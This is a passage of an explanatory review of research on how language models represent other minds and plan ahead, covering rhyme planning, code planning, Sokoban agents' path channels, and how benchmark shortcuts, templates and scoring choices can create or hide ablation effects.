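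Behavioural tests also suggest that much of the difficulty in theory of mind benchmarks is not specific to reasoning about minds. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) separates tracking the situation in a story from reasoning about beliefs by giving models a verified record of how the situation changes. Errors in tracking the situation explained most of the remaining failures, and the gap left for reasoning about beliefs was much smaller than earlier scores had suggested. Models may reason well about beliefs once they have the correct facts, or the benchmarks may require little such reasoning. The paper calls for tasks that stay hard even when the model has the record.

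If theory of mind relies on general-purpose parts of a model, it need not change along with the model's other statements about minds. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) compared theory of mind with how far models attribute minds to themselves. They intervened on the activations of instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and two Gemma-2 models. The models' ratings of their own consciousness, agency and similar traits rose by 1.2 to 2.9 points on scales from 0 to 10. Accuracy on three theory-of-mind benchmarks changed by +2.4, −4.2 and +0.8 percentage points, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

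The 4.2-point fall was close to significant (p = 0.063), but it did not recur in a follow-up, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026). The score on the same benchmark rose by 0.2 points in that study, while the models' average rating of their own minds rose from 2.2 to 4.8. Their ratings of human minds did not change significantly.

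This is a single dissociation, because no intervention lowered theory-of-mind scores while leaving the self-ratings unchanged. The two measures also differ in kind, since self-ratings record what a model is inclined to say about itself, while the benchmarks test whether it can work out what people think. The separation may not hold for every model. Kim and colleagues report that at the start of their research, suppressing claims of consciousness lowered theory-of-mind scores in all the models they examined, and that this changed as developers released new versions.

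## What has the method shown about planning?

Most research on planning inside language models goes back to one couplet from a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

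The team found these features with a cross-layer transcoder, an additional network trained to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward blocks from a small number of active features. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of ending the line with "like a starving rabbit". The words before the rhyme changed too, which matters because "like a starving" leads to an animal and "a powerful" doesn't. The team could also inject a word that doesn't rhyme, such as "green". In a sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only when applied at the line break.

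The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a model that outsiders can't inspect. Several teams have since looked for this kind of planning in open models and disagree about how common it is.

### Looking ahead by one word

Hanna and Ameisen based their two conditions for planning on the two effects in the carrot poem, the changed rhyme and the changed words before it. They applied this two-part test to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, starting with tasks in which the model has to look ahead by one word:

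| Choice | What the model has to anticipate | Results by number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | A noun such as "accountant" | Up to 1.7 billion, always "a"; at 4 and 8 billion, some cases of "an"; at 14 billion, over 80% of them |
| "is" or "are" | How many animals are left | Up to 1.7 billion, failure on "is"; at 4 billion, just below chance; from 8 billion, no errors |
| Spanish "el" or "la" | The gender of a noun | Improves with size, but never above 60% on "la" |

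The small models can do the subtraction in the second task. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". But they don't use the number early enough to choose the verb.

For each item, the researchers identified the features that were active just before the choice and promoted the planned word. Setting these features to zero made the right article less likely, but almost only when the right article was "an". Zeroing random active features occasionally did harm, and amplifying random features never helped.

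A "planning" feature might promote "an" directly, as a side effect of promoting "accountant". To check, the researchers amplified the planning features again while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the effect normally passes through later features that promote the article. Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word. This explanation is less plausible for "is" and "1 dog", where the planning features also worked.

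The test gave a similar but noisier result in Chinese, where the noun determines which measure word comes before it. Swapping the planning features of two sentences produced the expected measure word in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. That experiment used only ten sentences.

### Do models write towards a rhyme?

Writing a rhyming couplet requires looking ahead a whole line. Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters rhymed about 60% of the 985 couplets that Hanna and Ameisen gave it. They then suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and amplified those for another sound. The model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition.

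For the second condition, they removed the last word from the original line and from the line the model wrote under steering, then had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each case, so the steered line didn't seem to prepare for that rhyme any better than the original did. The features suggest this is because information about the rhyme sound stays at the end of the first line until the model is near the end of the second, when attention heads retrieve it.

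A few couplets showed planning over a short distance. Some features promoted a specific word, such as "night" in the phrase "in the night", shortly before the model wrote it. Amplifying such features in ordinary stories led the largest model to produce the word, adapt the words before it and stay coherent in only about 10% of cases.

Maar and colleagues reach a different conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3. They computed a steering vector from 85 first lines for each of two rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight":

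v = 1.5 × (average activation for "-ight" lines − average activation for "-ing" lines)

They added the steering vector v at a single token, usually the last word of the first line. After a line about a bird's wing, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with it.

To test for preparation, they deleted the first line and the rhyme word, then had the same model complete the remaining text. Without the first line, the model has nothing to rhyme with, so if it still ends "And stood for years, enduring every" with an "-ick" word more often than chance, the words already in the line must make that ending more likely. All 23 models scored above chance, and for most of them the steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as the ordinary lines led to the original one. The effect was weaker in the smaller models.

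Maar and colleagues' test is probably more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on while the model chose the last word, so the model could produce the new rhyme whatever words came before it. This may have hidden a modest difference between the two lines. But Maar and colleagues' vector may carry a topic as well as a sound, because many "-ight" lines are about light and night. A line about something golden will often end in "light" even if the model never planned a rhyme.

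Their experiment on articles has a similar problem. Steering at the question mark from "eye" towards "heart" made all 23 models use "an" less and "a" more before the noun appeared. But the activations used to make the vector may already contain the coming article as well as the noun. If so, the vector changes both words without the noun causing the article. Hanna and Ameisen's experiment with the other features held fixed gives better evidence, though only for Qwen-3.

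### Which token carries the rhyme?

The last word of the first line is the model's cue for the rhyme, and in the early layers its activations represent little more than the word itself. Replacing the activations of "fright" with those of "fear" in those layers is therefore almost the same as editing the prompt, rather than changing a plan. The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from elsewhere.

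Ma and Rui patched both places. These are the shares of lines that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations at every layer:

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma-3-27B, patching a single layer at the last word works up to about layer 30, after which patching the line break starts to work instead. Steering vectors gave the same pattern, with success rates of 85% to 95% at the line break in layers 30 to 40. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B.

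Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three had almost none. Patching all five switched the rhyme in 46% of lines. A stricter version, which passed on only what the heads had picked up from the last word, switched it in 57%. Patching random sets of heads never switched the rhyme.

These experiments don't test the second condition. The prompts already contained the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and the researchers scored only the rhyme. Gemma-3-27B uses rhyme information stored at the line break, but it may do so only when it reaches the end of the second line.

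Maar and colleagues looked at the words in between. In Gemma2 9B, they found two heads, in layers 30 and 31, that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second. In one couplet, the model originally preferred "every trick" to "sun and rain" by 2.6 (measured as a negative log-odds of −2.6 for the second phrase), and steering raised this value to 5.48. Copying only the two heads' steered activations into an unsteered run raised it to 4.61, which is

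(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 89%

of the full effect. In three other couplets, the two heads accounted for 59%, 93% and 66%. This is evidence that specific components carry rhyme information to the words before the rhyme, although four examples are too few to say how often it happens.

An ordinary next-word effect can also look like planning, depending on where researchers intervene. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to replicate the Anthropic result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The prompts were four-line poems missing only their last word. In one, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth reads "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words like "out" and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. Doing this at the final token raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, while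 doing it at any other token barely changed the probability.

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, presented this spike as a replication. According to a correction in July, the intervention works at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the model writes the rhyme word, and does nothing at the line break in either model. The experiment therefore shows that a feature for "around" can make "around" the next word, which doesn't require planning. It doesn't meet Hanna and Ameisen's first condition, that the planned word must come later than the next token.

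### Planning and improvising in code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Gemma-2-2B answered the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met the paper's criteria for planning. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write the word, so the team calls this improvisation.

The team then studied 60 basic Python problems that the instruction-tuned model could solve. They found planning in 13, improvisation in 11, and no clear case of either in the other 36. One problem is to sort pairs by their second element, which in Python means writing `x[1]` near the end of the line. When the model was about to write a comma after the name of the list, features for "1" were already active. When the team suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the "1", and failed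 the problem's tests.

Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. The problem asks for a function "to find" the nth tetrahedral number, and the model normally writes n(n+1)(n+2)/6. The team traces the plan for the "2" in that formula back to a feature at the word "find". But a transformer's activations can't depend on later words, and the problem names the number to compute only after "find", so the feature can't hold a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature does change the program, but more likely because it promotes "2" for some general reason and suppressing it disturbs everything that follows. The criteria would classify both cases as planning.

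Strong suppression also turned some programs into nonsense. The team labels those cases "can't say" instead of counting them as planning, and does the same when the supposed planned token already appears in the prompt.

The base model, which had no instruction training, solved all 11 of the improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. The gap is probably not due to chance, but the planning problems may be harder. In the tetrahedral problem, the base model had features for "2" and for a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula with the minus sign. When the team suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the right formula. The team concludes that instruction training helps models choose between plans they could already form. Maar and colleagues' planning measures also rose with instruction training. But in Hanna and Ameisen's tests, base models did slightly better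 on "a" and "an" and much worse on "is" and "are", so the effect seems to depend on the task.

### Predictable without being planned

A probe may predict a model's later words from its activations just because the text so far makes those words likely. If half of all stories open in a forest, and a fox appears in 60% of those but only 20% of the others, a probe that detects only "forest" will predict whether a fox appears with 70% accuracy, compared with 60% for always answering no. The model needn't have chosen an animal by then, since it can choose when it reaches the noun, with the forest still in its context.

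Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two ways in which information about later tokens can get into activations. With "breadcrumbs", the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones, like "forest" in this example. With "pre-caching", the model computes something now for use on later tokens. Even pre-caching isn't planning under the two-part test, because a model could store a rhyme sound for later use without choosing any earlier word to suit it.

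Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals Llama-3 8B would introduce, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at almost every layer. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept its original one. We would expect this if the choice depends on the rest of the prompt, which the intervention left unchanged. The wording before each animal wasn't specific to that animal either. In one sentence, "a small, curious fox" enters a garage, but many animals could be small and curious. An earlier study had treated successful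 probing in this task as evidence of planning.

Ma and Rui's probes face the same alternative explanation. As a control, the researchers used probes to predict tokens in ordinary text. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a guess based on word frequency, but they predicted rhyme words in couplets far more accurately at about that distance. So models don't encode distant words in all text, but rhyme words are also unusually easy to predict from the first line. The researchers point out that heads at the line break may attend to "fright" and copy its sound there even if nothing later uses the copy.

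Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, measured how much of this predictability comes from the text. They had four models write 500 long stories each. Another language model then divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each one by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of each event, probes predicted the labels of later events. The measure is average precision, which reflects how reliably a probe ranks events that have a label above those that don't. A constant guess scores the label's base rate. For the next event, averaged over the three labels:

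| Model | Base rate | Better of two main text predictors | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

In every model, the probes beat the base rate for at least four events ahead. But the text predictors, which used only a numerical summary of the story so far, achieved most of the probes' gain over the base rate, about four fifths of it in Qwen. Beyond the next event, the probes never clearly beat both text predictors. A reader could also predict some later events from the text, since a quarrel, for example, makes a later reconciliation more likely.

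The probes may predict the next event better than the text predictors do because the model is planning, or just because its activations summarise the story better. Steering didn't settle this. Jung and colleagues pushed OLMo along the probe's direction for relationship events, from the end of the prompt to the end of the story. At the second-highest strength, this raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and the opposite push lowered it by 24. At the highest strength, the share rose by 26 points and fell by 33, but 7 of the 100 stories with the positive push contained no events.

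The push continued at every token, so it may have made each passage more social as the model wrote it, without changing any plan. In Gemma, whose events the probes predicted best, strong pushes in either direction reduced relationship events, and many stories broke down. Jung and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show that the direction plays a role in normal writing.

### Plans that can be checked against moves

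In a game, researchers can compare a suspected plan with the moves that follow. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Two teams have studied networks called DRC agents, which learn Sokoban by trial and error. Nobody programs the agents to plan or gives them a model of the game. They process the board several times before each move and carry a memory from one move to the next. They solve more puzzles when they get extra processing time before the first move, which is one sign of planning.

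In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard than the two-part test. They require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained a probe to predict whether the agent will later push a box off each square of the board, and in which direction. A second probe did the same for the agent's own steps. Both probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the raw contents of the board around the square.

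That baseline is easy to beat because nine squares are too few to plan a route from. The plans themselves are more convincing. When Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and they could watch these paths change during processing. In one puzzle, the network first extended an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Breadcrumbs would not explain this change, since the board stayed the same. The researchers also report that they could steer the agent by editing its plans.

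Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found the plans without probes. Their DRC agent's memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square. In a "path channel" for moving right, a high number on a square means a box there will go right. They inspected every channel and found 59 that store such paths. The network's parameters extend the paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative values at walls and other obstacles then spread back along a path and erase its last steps, so an alternative can form.

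The team edited different channels in 10,000 situations to make the agent take a different next move:

| What the researchers edited | How often the agent made the new move |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold the next move | 99–100% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86% |
| Path channels for the agent | 53% |
| Directions from a probe for boxes | 83% |
| Directions from a probe for the agent | 21% |

The channels in the first row have the highest score but provide the least evidence about planning, because they sit just before the output. The path channels are more informative because they represent moves many steps ahead. Editing them worked better than editing along the probes' directions, especially for the agent's own path.

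To test whether the agent needs its stored plans, the researchers erased the path channels' state from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board, which keeps the activations close to normal. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 path channels, which cut the share by 41.3%, and the 37 other channels, which cut it by only 10.5%.

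The other 37 channels may still be important. They include the ones that hold the next move, which the network can recompute at every step, so erasing their memory does little harm. The comparison shows specifically that the agent depends on remembering paths. Four other networks that the team trained separately had similar channels.

### From a changed word to a changed score

The Sokoban ablation is the only one of these experiments that links chosen components to a score on a demanding planning test and includes a control of equal size. But it lacks a comparison with puzzles that require little planning. If erasing the path channels hurt performance just as much on puzzles that need only one or two pushes, the agent might have lost its ability to carry out moves rather than to plan them. The result also comes from a small network that only plays Sokoban.

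Hanna and Ameisen come closest among the language-model studies. Their ablations lowered the probability of the right article across a set of test items, more than random ablations did. But the test requires looking ahead by only one word, and the ablations almost exclusively hurt predictions of the less common article. The coding experiments use a more meaningful outcome, whether a program passes its tests. The team describes three problems in which suppression made the program fail, but doesn't report the pass rate under suppression across all 13 planning problems.

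In the rhyme experiments, most interventions replace one rhyme with another. They show which components select the rhyme, but they don't lower any score for planning, because a line that ends in "light" is as good as one that ends in "sing".

Some interventions do stop models from rhyming, but for reasons other than disrupting a plan. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features in Qwen-3 models that signal that a line is about to end. In all but the smallest model, under 20% of the couplets that had originally rhymed still did, and the text stayed fluent. These features control when the model looks back for the rhyme sound, and it has to do that even if it improvises the rhyme. Jacopin skipped the last four layers of Gemma 2 2B and got no rhymes in ten couplets, but removing those layers could damage almost any output.

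A more direct test would ablate the five heads in Gemma-3-27B and measure how often its couplets rhyme and how often its second lines still lead to the right rhyme after the first line is removed. If the heads help the model prepare for a rhyme, the second score should fall more than it does when random heads are ablated. The first score might hardly change, because the model could still attend to the last word of the first line when it produces the rhyme.

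## How can the benchmark create or hide an effect?

An ablation shows which components a test score depends on. If a model gets the right answers through a shortcut, these are the components that carry the shortcut, which researchers may mistake for components of theory of mind or planning. A shortcut can also hide a real effect, because disabling components that track beliefs leaves the score unchanged if the model can answer without them.

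### A story that word order solves

Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, examined an early set of computer-generated false-belief stories called ToM-bAbi. A story in its style runs like this:

> Isla entered the bathroom. Benjamin entered the bathroom. The cabbage is in the green pantry. Benjamin exited the bathroom. Isla moved the cabbage to the red drawer. Where will Benjamin look for the cabbage?

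They wrote a short set of rules that answers every question in the dataset without using any information about the characters. For questions with the word "look", the rules check whether "exited" appears after the sentence that says where the object is. If it does, the answer is the last place given for the object before the last "exited". Otherwise, it is the last place in the story. This gives "green pantry" here and "red drawer" in the true-belief twin, where nobody leaves. The joint score is 100%.

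Now imagine a language model that has learned this rule and has one attention head that finds the word "exited". With the head disabled, the model always names the last place:

| Question | Right answer | Head working | Head disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will Benjamin look? (He left) | Green pantry | Green pantry | Red drawer |
| Where will Benjamin look? (Nobody left) | Red drawer | Red drawer | Red drawer |
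| Where is the cabbage really? | Red drawer | Red drawer | Red drawer |
| Where will Isla look? (Benjamin left) | Red drawer | Green pantry | Red drawer |

The last row is evidence against calling the head a theory-of-mind component, although the first three rows make it look like one. In those three rows, disabling the head cuts false-belief accuracy from 100% to 0% without affecting anything else, and disabling a random head would probably have no effect. In the last row, Isla moved the cabbage herself, yet the model expects her to look in the pantry, and disabling the head corrects this answer. When an ablation corrects some answers about beliefs and ruins others, a shortcut is a likely cause.

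To remove such regularities, Le and colleagues built ToMi, the benchmark that AlKhamissi and colleagues later used. A single random generator produces every type of story, so a model can no longer tell the type from the word "exited". They also added distracting sentences, shuffled the order of events and asked about both characters. A story counts as solved only if the model answers every question about it correctly. On ToMi, the old rules still got 77.5% of the questions right but solved only 36.5% of the stories. One neural network averaged 77.2% but got only 12.6% of the simplest false-belief questions right.

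More recent benchmarks have shortcuts too. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had a language model read sample questions and propose rules for answering them. They then turned the rules into small programs and ran them on other questions. A rule counted as a shortcut if its accuracy was at least 20 percentage points higher than both guessing and always choosing the most common answer. They also looked for links between correct answers and features such as the length of an option.

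Zhong and colleagues audited eight benchmarks and found shortcuts in four. In Hi-ToM, where questions ask about beliefs nested up to four deep, a single rule about when one character leaves the scene gets 95% right. In FANToM, some questions offer an option with the phrase "does not provide", and that option is always wrong. ToMi also failed the audit, but the rules they describe for it cover questions about where the object really is or was at the beginning, so they don't explain the ablation results on ToMi, which come from belief questions.

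The same audit can help fix the benchmark. Before ablating anything, a researcher can look for rules that solve the test items and write new items on which those rules fail. She then measures the ablation's effect on each kind of item separately. If the score falls only on the items that a rule solves, the ablated component probably implements that rule.

Zhong and colleagues also show that training a model with 3 billion parameters on ExploreToM, another benchmark with shortcuts, raised its accuracy there from 49.5% to over 93% but lowered its accuracy on Hi-ToM from 38.5% to below 33%. An ablation study of the trained model on ExploreToM would start from a high score, but much of that score would depend on the shortcuts.

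### Small changes to the story

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) is the best-known demonstration that success on these tests can be fragile. Ullman took two stories that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly in Kosinski's study, including the one about Sam and the popcorn labelled "chocolate", and changed them so that the character should know the truth. GPT-3.5 mostly kept giving the old answer.

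Those failures are now history for the most part. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories on the same principles, because newer models may have seen Ullman's in training. They tested four models that reason in writing before they answer: GPT-5, a Claude model, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. Each score in the last column averages eight graded answers, two from each model:

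| Change to the story | GPT-3.5: probability of the wrong answer | Four newer models: score |
|---|---|---|
| The mislabelled container is transparent | 95% | 94% |
| The character can't read the label | 98% | 81% |
| A trusted friend has told her what is inside | 97% | 94% |
| She filled the container and labelled it herself | 87% | 88% |
| Someone moves an object between transparent containers | 94% | 13% |
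| The object is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0% |
| The character hears about the move by phone | 97% | 100% |

In both remaining failures, the character would see the moved object on returning. In one story, a flower stands on a chest and someone moves it onto a suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude classified this as a classic false-belief task and concluded that the character would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. They doubt that the models are just matching a familiar pattern, since this wouldn't explain the models' gains on other tests. But a model could reason well in general and still follow a familiar pattern here. The four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

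Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. A failure can have several causes, though, and Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to separate them by changing a few words at a time. In their stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say what she loves eating. They tested GPT-4, a model from 2023:

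| What the story says | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| … and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| … and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| … and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining transparency made no difference. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that Anna would recognise what she saw. The last version, which says that Anna recognises the contents, almost states what she knows, so it may have supplied the answer as well as the missing inference. Still, the results show that a model can fail a theory-of-mind item at a step before any reasoning about a mistaken belief. Ablating components involved in that step would also lower the score. Researchers can check for this by running the ablation on each version of the story. If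 the ablation no longer lowers the score once the story says that Anna recognises the contents, the components probably help the model infer what she knows from what she sees.

An accidental extra space before one sentence changed one of GPT-3.5's answers from "popcorn" (58%, against 36% for "chocolate") to "chocolate" (53%, against 39% for "popcorn"). Ablations can also flip answers this close just by disturbing the model slightly, so each item should appear in several wordings.

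### Does anyone's belief matter here?

Wagner and colleagues find that the first step in reasoning about another mind is missing from most tests. In this step, one decides whether to think about the other mind at all and how deeply, such as whether to consider what Maxi believes or what Maxi believes his mother believes. The second step is working out the belief.

To show that test questions reveal how many levels of belief they require, one study asked OpenAI models to give that number for each question in Hi-ToM and FANToM. GPT-4o was nearly always right, although both benchmarks are hard. The difficulty therefore lies mostly in reasoning correctly about the beliefs. When a model gets an answer wrong, the score doesn't show whether it ignored the character's mind or reasoned about it badly. A right answer doesn't show that the model considered anyone's mind if the question could be answered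 without doing so.

Ablation studies inherit this gap. If some components help a model notice that a belief matters, disabling them may cost nothing on tests whose questions already mention beliefs. An item that leaves the decision to the model could look like this:

> Maxi's mother has moved his chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one. She is leaving for work, and he is coming in to get it. What should she tell him before she goes?

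Suppose a woman in a story moves something. She should tell a man about the move if he was outside, but needn't if he watched her. A good test would mix pairs of stories that differ only in whether he saw the move with stories in which nobody's beliefs matter. Ullman's stories with transparent containers test for the opposite mistake, attributing a false belief to someone who can see the truth.

Predicting what people will do also differs from acting on the prediction. Van Duijn and colleagues call these literal and functional theory of mind and report that the first doesn't always carry over to the second. Nickel and colleagues describe research by Riemer and colleagues in which models predicted that an opponent would always play rock, yet struggled to adapt their own play.

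Newer models do better in games. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested people and language models against programs that reason about their opponent to varying depths. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted its depth of reasoning to the program and outperformed people. It did about as well as people in another game, where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while the employer decides whether to inspect.

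Winning is also an imperfect measure of theory of mind. When the researchers had three older models predict the employer's choice before making their own, all three earned more, but only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though it predicted worse than chance. Similarly, *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind* concludes that models can change people's minds through rhetoric, without explicit reasoning about what those people know or want. Researchers who ablate a model during a game should therefore score its predictions as well as its winnings, and use opponents that call for different strategies.

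### Familiar items and familiar templates

A model may have seen a test item and its answer during training. An ablation could then lower the score by disabling the components that recall the answer. It could also damage the model's ability to work out the answer without lowering the score, because the components that recall it are intact. Researchers can write new items to address this, but they need to change more than the names. For example, swapping the popcorn and the chocolate makes a memorised answer wrong. Researchers can then run the ablation on the published items and on new ones of equal difficulty, and compare the effects.

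A related problem arises when researchers select and test components with the same story template. Suppose a researcher selects attention heads using stories about Maxi's chocolate and tests them on stories about Anna's keys. The items are new, but both sets contain "comes back in" and "Where will ... look?", so the heads may be responding to those phrases. It helps to use different templates for the two steps, such as stories about moved objects for selection and stories about mislabelled containers for testing.

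Steele and colleagues tested their interventions on items they had not used to find the subspaces. The worked examples in their prompts used different verbs and templates from the test questions, though they acknowledge that they had only a few templates overall. They also varied which of two painters acted last, to catch models that just name the most recent colour. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right on questions about what an observer believes, but its accuracy was 28 percentage points higher when the painter the observer had seen acted last than when that painter acted first. Three models with 7 billion parameters did well in either order.

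### How the answer is scored

A preference for one answer letter can distort the measured effect of ablation as well as steering. Suppose a model scores 80% on 100 items, but answers "a" every time after an ablation. If "a" is right for 60 items, its score falls by 20 points. If "a" is right for only 30, the same damage lowers its score by 50 points. If every item is presented in both orders and the model gets credit only when both answers are right, the damaged model scores zero in either case.

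The wording of the options can also reveal the correct answer. *ToMATO (2025)*, a benchmark built from conversations between language models, tested whether particular words appear in correct options more or less often than chance would predict. It found fewer such words in its own options than in those of the three other benchmarks it compared.

Length matters when researchers compare the probabilities of whole answers. The log-probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens:

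log P(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

When answers are scored by their total log-probability, a three-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 scores −2.08. A one-token answer with probability 0.2 scores higher, at −1.61. Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives −0.69 and −1.61, so the longer answer scores higher. An ablation that lowers every token's log-probability by 0.3 lowers the longer answer's total by 0.9 and the shorter answer's by 0.3. Options with equal numbers of tokens avoid this length effect.

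Researchers must also choose between comparing the probabilities of possible answers and letting the model write its answer. Suppose an intact model gives "green" a probability of 0.6 and "blue" 0.3, and an ablation reduces these to 0.002 and 0.001. Green is still twice as likely as blue, so a comparison of probabilities shows no damage, but the model will now write something else. Scoring only the written answer could make this look like a loss of theory of mind. It's safer to report both scores, along with the share of written answers that name neither option.

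### Scores with no room to move

If a model already fails a test, the test can't show what an ablation removes. Steele and colleagues therefore intervened only on models with at least 7 billion parameters. If every item is easy for a model, the model may lose much of its ability before it makes a mistake. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* therefore avoids older tests such as ToMi, on which models that reason in writing already score close to the maximum.

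An ablation can seem to impair theory of mind selectively only because the theory-of-mind test is harder than the control task. Suppose that accuracy depends on a model's margin m through the logistic curve 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), and that an ablation lowers the margin by 0.4 on every task. Accuracy on a false-belief test falls from 60% to 50%, while accuracy on an easy control task falls from 99% to 98.5%. Judged by accuracy, the ablation looks twenty times as harmful to theory of mind, although it lowered both margins equally. Researchers should choose control tasks on which the intact model scores about as well as on the target task, and report the change in margin.

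### Writing around the damage

Written reasoning can give a damaged model another way to reach the answer. Suppose a head normally carries Maxi's belief from the middle of the story to the question. With the head disabled, the model could still write "Maxi didn't see the move, so he thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard" and then copy the answer from that sentence. The ablation would seem harmless, even though the model needs the head whenever it answers without writing out its reasoning.

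Whether writing helps depends on the item. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, tested six open models from 2023 and 2024 on 1,088 questions. Each model answered directly or first wrote down what the character believed after every sentence. These are the average accuracies for some of the stories:

| Type of story | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
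|---|---|---|
| Classic false belief | 67% | 90% |
| A known trickster gives misleading information | 36% | 61% |
| Extra, unrelated details | 67% | 79% |
| Transparent container | 39% | 44% |
| "In" changed to "on" or similar | 33% | 24% |
| The object changes state by itself | 56% | 44% |
| The belief follows from someone's tastes | 38% | 26% |

Each model answered only about a dozen questions of each type, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Writing out their reasoning also lowered the models' accuracy on many control questions, including ones about what was really true. Nickel and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning can reduce the weight of an important early detail, such as the fact that a character can't read. Correct reasoning correlated with correct answers (0.31 to 0.58), so the models probably used what they wrote to some extent.

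De Haan and colleagues found similar results on their altered stories, where Claude earned 71% of the possible score with written reasoning and 50% without it. An ablation study that allows written reasoning may therefore measure something quite different from one that requires an immediate answer.

Running the ablation both ways is the simplest check. To locate the damage more precisely, a researcher can have one copy of the model write the reasoning and another give the answer:

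| Who writes the reasoning | Who answers | What a lower score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated model | Intact model | The damage affects the reasoning as written |
| Intact model | Ablated model | The damage affects how the model uses the written reasoning |

### Planning tests have their own shortcuts

The standard three-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle has a seven-move solution that appears in many textbooks. A model that reproduces this solution from memory gets full marks without planning, and an ablation that stops it from doing so would appear to damage planning. Starting the discs in an unusual arrangement makes the memorised sequence useless. If an ablation hurts performance on the standard puzzle much more than on the altered one, it has probably damaged recall.

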